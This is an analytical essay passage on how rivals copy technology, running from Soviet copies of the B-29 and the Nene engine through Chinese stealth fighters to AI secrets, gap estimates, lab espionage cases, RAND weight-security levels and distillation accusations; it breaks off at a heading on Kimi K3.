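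Britain had sold the Nene engine widely and licensed it to manufacturers in several countries, including the United States and France, so the Soviet Union might have got one some other way. The Soviet Union also had captured German jet engines, German engineers and its own jet designers. The British sale probably saved it a few years of work just before the Korean War.

The two copies were not equally useful. By late 1951 MiG-15s were shooting down so many B-29s over Korea that the Americans stopped using them for daylight raids. The Tu-4, with the same weaknesses, was therefore already out of date as a day bomber four years after its first flight. If copying a weapon takes *c* years and the weapon stays useful for *u* years after the copying starts, the copier gets

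*u* − *c*

years of use from it. With a *u* of 10 and a *c* of 2, that is eight years. If copying takes nine years, it is one.

### Gilli and Gilli on modern fighters

Gilli and Gilli argue that *c* has grown enormously. They compare Germany's response to HMS Dreadnought with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Britain launched the Dreadnought, a battleship that made all others obsolete, in 1906. Germany matched it within three to five years, although it had only slightly more than a decade of experience in building warships and its navy had ignored reports about the new design. At Jutland in 1916, German gunnery was almost as accurate as British, with 2.3 percent of shells hitting their targets compared with 2.45 percent. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and still had nothing equal to the F-22 twenty years later.

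China had more help than Germany. Its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters. It got hold of an American F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, and Russia licensed it to build Su-27 fighters and trained its workers. But the Chinese engines for China's own version of the Su-27 at one point needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with every 400 hours for the Russian engines. From 2010 to 2015 China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines, but the engine intended for its J-20 stealth fighter exploded in a ground test in 2015.

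Stealth aircraft are hard to copy partly because they must be built so precisely. If three screws stick out by less than an eighth of an inch, radar can detect the aircraft. Software has also grown, from 1,000 lines of code in a fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35. Above all, building such an aircraft takes a whole organisation, and more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35. Much of what they know is tacit, as it is in nuclear weapons. Even the United States would have had to spend $10 billion to restart F-22 production six years after stopping it, the air force estimated.

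The Dreadnought was easier to copy partly because much of its technology was commercial. According to an opinion article in Airforce Technology, its turbines came from electricity generation and its explosives from dynamite. Germany had excellent companies in both fields, and Krupp made better armour than the British did. China in the 1990s had no aircraft company of comparable quality. The comparison therefore mixes two explanations: fighters were more complex than the Dreadnought, and China was further behind than Germany had been. The Gillis reply that foreign investment and spying should have made up for China's late start, but companies don't learn to design fighter engines through investment in making airliner parts.

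Precision and software explain better than the number of parts why modern combat aircraft are harder to copy. Gilli and Gilli say a combat aircraft had tens of thousands of components in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s, but the B-29 already had about 105,000, and Tupolev still copied it.

They also underestimate what China saved. They put the cost of a J-20 at $100–120 million and that of an F-22 at $143million, and call this an advantage of 14 to 20 percent, but those figures give 16 to 30 percent. The J-20 took about twenty years, as long as the F-22, which is the same result as with the B-29. But to measure the time China saved, we would need to know how long it would have taken without any foreign technology, and nobody knows that.

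*Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) continued the argument in the same journal as the original article. Perhaps the most important point for a government deciding what to protect is that an inferior copy can still be dangerous. A J-20 that loses to an F-22 in single combat can still threaten the tanker aircraft that an F-22 needs over the Pacific, and the United States stopped making F-22s in 2011.

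### Chinese engines since 2019

China's engineers have made more progress than the Gillis' article might suggest. Two years later, ISIC Japan's *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021) identified the engine as the only area where the J-20 appeared inferior to its American and Russian counterparts. It forecast that the intended engine, the WS-15, would be in service around 2025.

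By 2025 China had stopped relying on Russian engines for its new fighters. Most of them, including J-20 stealth fighters, used an older Chinese engine, the WS-10. The air force had at least 200 J-20s, and photographs taken since 2023 appear to show some with the newer WS-15. In September 2025 the navy showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35, taking off from an aircraft carrier. The worst weakness of Chinese engines was how soon they needed overhauling. China publishes little about this, so outsiders cannot tell whether its engines now equal American ones.

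Controls on know-how and equipment may not work better than controls on products, judging by airliner engines. An airline needs an engine that runs for many thousands of hours with low fuel and repair costs, whereas an air force can accept one that wears out sooner and costs more to run. China's C919 airliner flies on engines from CFM, a French-American company, and in 2025 the United States briefly suspended supplies. Chinese airlines have used CFM engines since the 1980s and have had plenty of chances to study them. Analysts think the designers of China's WS-10 engine learned a lot from an early CFM model, but the WS-10 took more than twenty years to develop and powers fighters, not airliners. China has been testing its own replacement for the C919's engine for years.

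The Gillis claimed only that copying would be slow and expensive, not that China would fail. That claim has held up well, but judging by China's newest fighters, the American lead in engines now looks long but temporary.

### Stealth and a Soviet textbook

Stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, began with a piece of basic science that the Soviet Union gave away. A radar sends out radio waves and listens for the echo. The distance at which it can detect an aircraft grows only with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, σ, which measures the strength of the echo:

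range ∝ σ^(1/4)

Halving the radar echo shortens the detection range by only 16 percent. To cut the range from 200 km to 20 km, designers have to make the echo 10,000 times weaker, which requires calculating where every part of it comes from.

Engineers could already calculate the radar echo from a flat panel reasonably well, but not the weaker waves that come off its edges. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist in Moscow, worked out a correction for the edges and published it in a book in 1962. Soviet censors apparently saw no military use for it. The US Air Force had the book translated in 1971, and a few years later Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at Lockheed, realised he could use the correction in a computer program. The program divided an aircraft into flat panels, calculated the echo from each panel and its edges, and added them up. The F-117 stealth aircraft has a faceted shape because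 the computers of the time could not handle curved surfaces.

Lockheed used Ufimtsev's theory to design an aircraft whose shape would barely fly. Gilli and Gilli say that without its flight software the F-117 "could not even taxi straight". The software drew on more than twenty years of work on computer-assisted flight control. Lockheed also had to make surfaces and joints with extraordinary accuracy. Soviet designers could read Ufimtsev's work in the original Russian, but they had weaker computers and took little interest in an aircraft of that shape. The United States had the F-117 ready for combat in 1983 but did not admit that it existed until 1988.

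To prevent this, a Soviet censor in 1962 would have had to foresee the computers and flight controls that would make the book useful. The Americans had an easier task, because they knew which aircraft they were hiding and could limit access to one factory and one airfield. The Soviet Union (later Russia) and China knew about stealth by the end of the 1980s, but neither had its own stealth fighter in service until China did in 2017.

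### Which products a rival can copy

The cases differ mainly in what the copier still lacked once it had the product or the plans.

| Technology | What the copier had | What it still lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spinning, United States | One trained worker | Little | Working mill about a year after he arrived |
| B-29, Soviet Union | Three complete aircraft | Some materials and measurements | Copy flew in about two years |
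| Nene, Soviet Union | Several engines | A heat-resistant alloy | Engine in a fighter within about 15 months, copies soon after |
| Submarine propellers, Soviet Union | Stolen information | Accurate milling machines | Depended on foreign machines |
| Stealth fighter, China | Stolen data, a wreck, foreign engines | Reliable engines, software, experience | About twenty years |

A product is fairly safe to sell if examining it reveals little about how to make it and if production needs an industrial base that few countries have. A modern airliner engine meets both conditions. Controls on a product fail if it is simple enough for one good workshop to understand, or if so many customers have it that a rival can always get one. They fail even for a very complex product if the rival's industry is nearly as good as the seller's. The Tu-4 was complex, but Soviet factories could already make most of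 what it needed.

Bucy's report was therefore mostly right about jet engines and semiconductors in 1976, but it would have been bad advice about the Nene in 1946. A government also has to repeat the assessment, because the rival's industry improves. China began making a descendant of the Nene in 1956 with Soviet drawings and instructors, the kind of active teaching that Bucy ranked highest. It then took more than fifty years to produce a modern fighter engine reliable enough to use in large numbers.

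Know-how is easier to control than products only when it belongs to an organisation. Britain had to stop thousands of individuals, any of whom could have taken the know-how abroad as Slater did. The American government could concentrate on a few companies and their contracts, because a jet engine maker has to send whole teams, with documents and test equipment, to teach a foreign factory its methods. Keystone machines are harder to control than a company's know-how but easier than an individual's. They are few and hard to hide, but a buyer may need only eight of them.

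## Can the ideas behind AI be kept from a rival?

Training a leading AI model takes a whole organisation, as building a jet engine does, but one engineer can sometimes carry the central idea in his head. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are just a few lines of code. Sastry and colleagues judged that it is hard to keep others from using algorithms, but they based this mostly on already published methods. The leading American companies no longer publish most of their methods.

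### From open papers to closed laboratories

Until about 2022, published papers contained most of what a rival needed to know to build a leading language model. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all such models, in 2017. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the sources of its training text, although the company did not release the weights. In March 2022 DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published the results of more than 400 training runs, which showed how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. Most earlier models had been too large for the amount of text they were trained on, so anyone who read the paper could train a better model for the same money.

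OpenAI stopped publishing such details a year later. Its report on GPT-4 in March 2023 left out the model's size, hardware, compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. That year Google told its researchers to hold back papers until it had turned the work into products, according to the Washington Post. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months.

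The companies still publish test results and a good deal of safety research. But the average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the fall may come from changes in the questions and in the companies covered. The companies have also tightened internal discipline. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*, and the researchers published a letter about it.

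Most Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, and DeepSeek and several others also publish detailed papers on their methods. American engineers can therefore read how DeepSeek trains its models, while DeepSeek's engineers have to guess how OpenAI does it.

### o1 and R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1, with one attempt at each problem, solved 74 percent of the problems on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad team. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, had solved 12 percent. OpenAI did not publish the training method, and it showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

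Rivals could still learn a lot from the announcement. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training makes the successful ones more likely. Its graphs showed accuracy rising steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI also published a few complete chains of reasoning, in which the model identified mistakes and tried other approaches. A rival could conclude that the approach worked, that it worked very well for mathematics, and that it was worth a lot of compute.

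A rival could not tell whether OpenAI graded every step of the model's reasoning or only the final result, or whether the model searched through many branching possibilities before it replied. Many outsiders guessed that OpenAI used step-by-step grading or search. DeepSeek tried both and reported that it could not get either to work well at scale.

The method that DeepSeek published with its R1 model on 20 January 2025 is simpler. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. A program checks each final result, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution, and gives it a reward *r*, which in the simplest case is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets a score that compares it with the rest of its group:

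*A* = (*r* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answers score 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes everything the model wrote in the two right answers a little more likely, and everything in the six wrong ones a little less likely. If all eight are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard for it.

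A model can learn to reason without examples of good reasoning. In an experiment that used only this kind of training, DeepSeek's model went from solving 15.6 percent of AIME problems on the first attempt to solving 71 percent, and its answers grew longer as it learned to check its own work. R1 itself also learned from several thousand such examples, and it roughly matched o1 by DeepSeek's figures.

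*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which tracks models on a set of machine-learning tasks, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model. R1 came out four months after the early version of o1, while open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

DeepSeek had a head start, which makes the four months it took less suspicious. It had published the scoring formula in February 2024, seven months before o1, in a paper on training models to do mathematics. It released a preview of its reasoning model only ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. On the same day as R1, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a similar method that also did without step-by-step grading and search. One leak from OpenAI would not easily explain both. Several people likewise invented the dynamo, and several discovered the neutrons from fission, within months of each other because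 they were all working from the same published science.

None of this rules out a leak. A tip to check only the final answer would have fitted in a text message, left no trace in DeepSeek's paper and saved months of failed experiments. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of training on its models' answers, which DeepSeek denied doing deliberately. R1 shows that a competent team could find a method good enough to match o1 once it knew that such a method was worth looking for, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI used the same one.

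OpenAI may have gained more from its silence before announcing o1 than from its secrecy afterwards. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q\*, which some of its staff believed could be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. The model could only do mathematics at the level of schoolchildren, but its success made them optimistic. Later reports linked Q\* to o1. If those reports were right, OpenAI kept its lead for at least ten months by saying nothing, and for about four more after it said that the idea worked. A company can't stay silent indefinitely, though, because it has to announce a model in order to sell it.

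### How far behind are the followers?

Most measurements of the gap between models use a simple subtraction. If a follower's model comes out on date D, and the first leading model to score at least as well came out on date T, then

gap = D − T

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this to an index of hard tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 51 in June 2026 and matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. By then the best closed model had reached 60. The 3.4 months is therefore the time since the leaders were at 51. How long GLM's makers will need to reach 60 is a separate matter, and nobody will know until they do.

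The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (May 2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the latest leading models but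 did not express the gap in months.

The latest estimate that compares countries comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity concerned about AI risk. In late 2026 it estimated that China's best models were six and a half months behind America's across dozens of tests.

| Source | Comparison | Measured on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier figure | Open and closed | Combined index | 3 months |
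| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open and closed | Combined index | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Open and closed | Hacking tests | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed | Hacking tests | 4–7 months |
| 80,000 Hours, late 2026 | China and United States | Dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

The trend is unclear, since Epoch AI's estimate of the gap grew by a month while AISI's shrank by two or three. Some of the figures measure the lag of open models, which is only a rough guide to China's lag because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. Developers can also tune a model to well-known public tests, which probably makes the followers look closer than they are. Still, all of these estimates are well under a year.

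### What the gap measures

A gap of six months reflects every difference between the two sides, including chips, money, data, staff and luck with release dates. Secrecy is only one factor, and 80,000 Hours' own figures show how hard it is to isolate. 80,000 Hours says the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, which researchers estimate should by itself put China about 13 months behind. It attributes the shorter gap to distillation, which the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says closes about half the gap and has the same effect as having four times as many chips.

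These numbers fit together if every doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months. The gap in months is then

gap = 3.25 × log₂(C × M / R)

where C is the American advantage in compute, M the advantage from unpublished methods, and R everything that Chinese companies make up through copying, spying, reading papers and inventing things themselves. With a C of 16 and an R of 4, the gap is 6.5 months if M is 1, meaning that the secret methods are worth nothing. But suppose that the secrets double the value of every American chip and that Chinese companies make up a factor of 8. M is then 2, R is 8, and the gap is still 6.5 months.

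The measured gap is therefore consistent with American companies' secrets being worthless, but also with their being valuable and either leaking or being matched by Chinese companies' own secrets. To tell these apart, somebody would have to give American and Chinese teams the same chips and data and compare the results. Release dates are also an imprecise measure of the gap, because a company that spends three months testing a finished model looks three months less advanced than it is.

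### People who carry ideas

American AI laboratories depend heavily on researchers from China, the country they most want to keep out. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 percent of the top AI researchers working in the United States came from China and 37 percent from the United States itself. In 2019 the shares were 27 and 31 percent, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*, a Romanian news report. The 2022 figures count authors of papers at a leading conference, so they are a poor guide to who works at companies that have stopped publishing.

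Few of these researchers go back. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. This is very good for American research but less reassuring about secrets, because ten people are more than enough to carry an idea like the one behind o1. Skill is harder to transfer, and a laboratory that keeps 87 of its 100 best people keeps most of their skill.

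The best-documented theft was of know-how rather than ideas. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, spent about a year copying confidential files to a private account, starting in May 2022. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors showed the jury more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding had meanwhile founded a company in China, and one of its documents, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, mentioned experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

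In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding, while copying the files, knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. In September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison. The standard range for the remaining counts was zero to six months, which the judge thought did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

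There is no public sign that anyone in China built a supercomputer from Ding's files. The files would have been hard to use without Google's chips, which Google did not sell, and without the engineers who had made the software work. A short prison sentence is a weak deterrent when a start-up in the same field may be worth millions.

### Bugs, spies and guards

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and accused him of hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive meeting room. Prosecutors say they found more than 160 hours of recordings on his laptop, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. He has pleaded not guilty, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, and his lawyers say the government has no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence. Prosecutors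 did not allege spying in the criminal complaint, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, but they have said that he may have wanted to help his own business, a foreign government or both.

OpenAI says it has seen no sign that he took model weights, source code or customer data. The allegations remain unproven, and the meetings described so far seem to have been more about deals than training methods. But a microphone in the right room could pick up which research projects a company is funding and which it has abandoned. This kind of outline helped Soviet engineers in 1945, and a company could not detect its loss by checking a log of downloaded files.

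Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). AI companies have started to protect themselves. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation which found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and put "tented spaces" and turnstiles in its offices. Anthropic had recruited from American intelligence for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building that houses its most advanced AI laboratory. Anthropic also told investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities, and that it expected more such applications.

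Jacob Coxon, who worked on model training at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years before resigning in September 2026, said on a podcast that he was 90 percent sure China already had spies in both companies. He gave no evidence. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro* (2026), he named no suspects and said he did not want a witch hunt. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible.

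Coxon's figure is plausible. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them, and each had only about a 1 in 4,300 chance of being a spy, there would be a 90 percent chance of at least one spy. But a single spy anywhere would make the claim true, so we can infer very little from it about how much China is getting. A spy in the sales department would not have the access to technical secrets that Klaus Fuchs had. Triolo is right to worry about the effect on the innocent, since an accusation without names casts suspicion on every Chinese employee. Coxon himself expects the companies to end up barring Chinese citizens, and calls this sad because they are his friends. If he is right, the companies would lose many of their best researchers to catch a handful of spies, and some of those researchers would take their skills to China.

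Coxon also said the laboratories do not run background checks on their staff. Anthropic told the Financial Times it vets its staff strictly. An outsider cannot tell which account is closer to the truth, or how much changed after Coxon left.

### China's own restrictions

China has controlled ideas less tightly than people and companies. In August 2020, while the American government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added content-recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

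The clearest case is Manus, a company with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer. Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. In January China's commerce ministry announced that it would check whether the deal complied with its rules on technology exports and foreign investment. In March the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the deal and told the companies to cancel it.

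Manus had built its product largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's, so it had no great scientific secret for China to protect. China was trying to keep the team and its know-how. It could do this even after the company had left China, because the founders were still Chinese citizens and had returned to its jurisdiction. But cancelling the purchase could not erase whatever the two companies' engineers had taught each other in the four months since the deal was agreed.

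### Secret methods or scale

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for guarding ideas in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that rivals could stay close by reading published research only while the laboratories kept publishing. He expected the laboratories' unpublished methods to be worth as much in the following years as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and he thought the laboratories were guarding them badly.

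This estimate looks too high given the measured gap, unless the methods have been guarded as badly as he feared. At 3.25 months for each doubling, methods worth a factor of 10 would add almost 11 months to the 13-month lead that the chips should already give. For the gap to be only six and a half months, Chinese companies would have to be making up a factor of 40 by other means. They may make up some of it by spying, but a factor that large is hard to believe.

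The argument is more convincing in a more modest form, in which the lead consists of many small improvements instead of one secret. Twenty improvements that each make training 5 percent more efficient multiply to a factor of 2.65. A rival that finds half of them is still behind by a factor of 1.63 in efficiency, or a little over two months. No single paper, tip or departing employee reveals all of them, and an announcement like OpenAI's does not even reveal that they exist.

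Others think that scale matters more than ideas. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that if progress comes mainly from making models larger, a rival will gain little by stealing ideas about algorithms, because there is no AI equivalent of the implosion design. Spies would gain more if progress depended on abstract breakthroughs, but they would still struggle to steal what researchers call taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. People learn it by working for years alongside someone who has it.

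*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, supports the case for scale. For the largest models, it attributes most of the gain in training efficiency since 2012 to two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Google and DeepMind published both. The gains also grew with the amount of compute, so a company with fewer chips gets less out of the same idea. But the study mainly covers the years before reasoning models, when the important methods were still public, so it cannot show what laboratories have found since they stopped publishing.

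The value of a stolen training method also depends on how many chips the thief has. A rival with plenty of chips could use the method within weeks, while a company without enough compute would have to wait, as the Soviet Union waited for plutonium. Keeping ideas secret therefore matters most against the rivals that are already closest to catching up. Outsiders don't know how long the smaller secrets last, because they can time only the ones that have come out.

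## Can a trained AI model be kept from a rival?

A company can keep its training methods secret and still fail to keep the trained model from a rival. The rival might steal the weights, train its own model on the original's answers (distillation), or buy access.

| Route | What the rival ends up with | What it still needs | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | The complete model | Chips to run it | No |
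| Distillation | Its own model, with some of the same abilities | A good model to start from, and chips to train it | No |
| Buying access | Answers, for as long as the seller allows | Money | It can end the access but not take back the answers |

### What a thief gets

Stolen weights are more useful than a stolen bomb design because they let the thief skip the expensive step, which in AI is training the model on thousands of chips for months. Soviet physicists had the American bomb design in 1945 but had to wait until 1949 for plutonium. Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic*, a Cypriot news report, says stealing the weights could save the thief billions of dollars, and that the thief could also run the model without the developer's safeguards.

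The thief still needs chips to run the model. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy needs a few dozen, which almost any government could obtain, so a small team of state hackers could start using a stolen model at once. Offering it to a whole country's businesses would take large data centres.

The file is large, but it can be moved. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the size of their models, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 consists of 2.8 trillion numbers. At one byte each, that is 2.8 terabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit line can carry in a little over six hours. The hackers who took 50 terabytes from Pentagon servers moved about 18 times as much data.

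Stolen weights go out of date quickly, though. A rival that is six and a half months behind catches up on the day of the theft, but its engineers still do not know how to build the next model. The theft saves them at most six and a half months, because they would have had an equally good model by then anyway. They could gain more by stealing again or by using the stolen model to speed up their own research.

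### RAND's five levels

The usual standard for judging how well a company protects its weights comes from RAND (2024), an American research institute. RAND listed 38 ways to attack, from tricking an employee to a military takeover. It also sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and set a security level to match each.

| Level | Whom it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
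| 2 | Professional hackers making a limited effort |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The best state agencies when the target is a top priority |

Level 1 includes only standard precautions, while the highest level includes some that RAND did not think were feasible in 2024. RAND also recommended several steps that companies could take within a year, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer employees access to them. None of these steps was common at the time.

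RAND estimates that an amateur has less than a 20 percent chance of finding and using an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software. For the most capable state, the chance is over 80 percent. A state can also try many methods and needs only one to work. If it had just a 5 percent chance with each of the 38, and they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.95³⁸ = 0.86

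The attack methods are not really independent, and few states would consider a military takeover. But a company that blocks only the most likely attacks may still have its model stolen.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3 on Rand's security scale. Companies at that level can probably keep out criminals, but not a skilled and determined state agency. The rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah. *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, by Gupta, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

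Anthropic's own statements make the rating believable. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) says Anthropic admitted in an August risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and added that no leading developer had reached the required level. But newmoney's *Financial Times*, a Greek summary of the story, points out that a low rating is not evidence of a theft.

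To reach a higher level, the companies would have to cut important systems off from outside networks, check their suppliers more closely and restrict what employees can reach. Rosen expects this to slow their research. A 10 percent slowdown would set a company back about five weeks a year against a less careful competitor. The company would bear all of that loss, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on the country. Ding and Dafoe's idea of an externality fits this case well, and it supports the view of Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, that the government should oblige the companies to do more.

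Some abilities would be worth stealing even if they gave an advantage for only a few months. In the same week, the NSA said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although it did not consider the risk immediate or widespread. It also warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. A state that stole a model able to break the encryption could read years of old messages before the model was out of date.

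### Why answers are also training data

A company can lock up its weights, but it has to hand over the model's answers, because customers pay for them. Each answer can also help to train another model. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model, the "teacher", and trains its own model, the "student", to make the teacher's answers more likely. The training lowers this sum:

−[ln *p*(*y*₁) + ln *p*(*y*₂) + … + ln *p*(*y*ₙ)]

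Here *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the words of the teacher's answer, and each *p* is the probability the student assigns to that word after processing the question and the words before it. A word assigned a probability of 10 percent adds 2.3 to the sum, and one assigned 90 percent adds 0.1. Developers use the same formula to train on any other text, so a customer who receives an answer can use it as training data without converting it.

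Stolen weights are more useful for training a rival model than answers bought from the original. A customer normally sees only the words the model chose, but someone with the weights can also see the probability of every word it might have used instead, and so can learn more from each answer. The thief can also keep generating answers without anyone being able to cut off access.

Fedasiuk (*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, 2026) argues that a ban on distillation would be technically unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can rearrange a model's answers into training data. He also points out that every AI laboratory uses distillation, often on its own models. American companies have also used it on each other's models. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output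 to train his company xAI's models.

Bucy's task force thought that a finished product gives away little and that active teaching gives away a lot. A language model is a finished product, but people buy it largely to have things explained to them, so it belongs at both ends of the task force's ranking. The seller can hold back part of the explanation, as OpenAI did when it showed customers only a summary of o1's reasoning. It can also delay the sale, since nobody outside the company can distil a model before they have access to it. Both measures make the product less valuable to honest customers.

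### The accusations

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on distillation by Chinese companies. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 study by an American think tank, collects them. Anthropic attributes at least 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to operators linked to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The Alibaba exchanges took place over 45 days in spring 2026, at an average of 640,000 a day. (SCSP's headline total of 44.8 million is slightly less than the sum of these figures, apparently because it uses a rounded number for the last three companies.)

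SCSP warns that these allegations come from one company and that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much each company learned. DeepSeek has the smallest count, but the first stage of R1's training used only several thousand examples of good reasoning, so 150,000 well-chosen answers could have mattered more than millions of casual ones.

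The American government went further in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, and says they took billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

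Some of the evidence in the advisory conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek used a list of American models to train V3 and R1, but R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the models on the list, such as GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the list does little to explain how DeepSeek matched o1. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. The main accusation could still be true, and the agencies may have secret evidence, but these mistakes are a reason to be careful with the details.

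### Kimi K3

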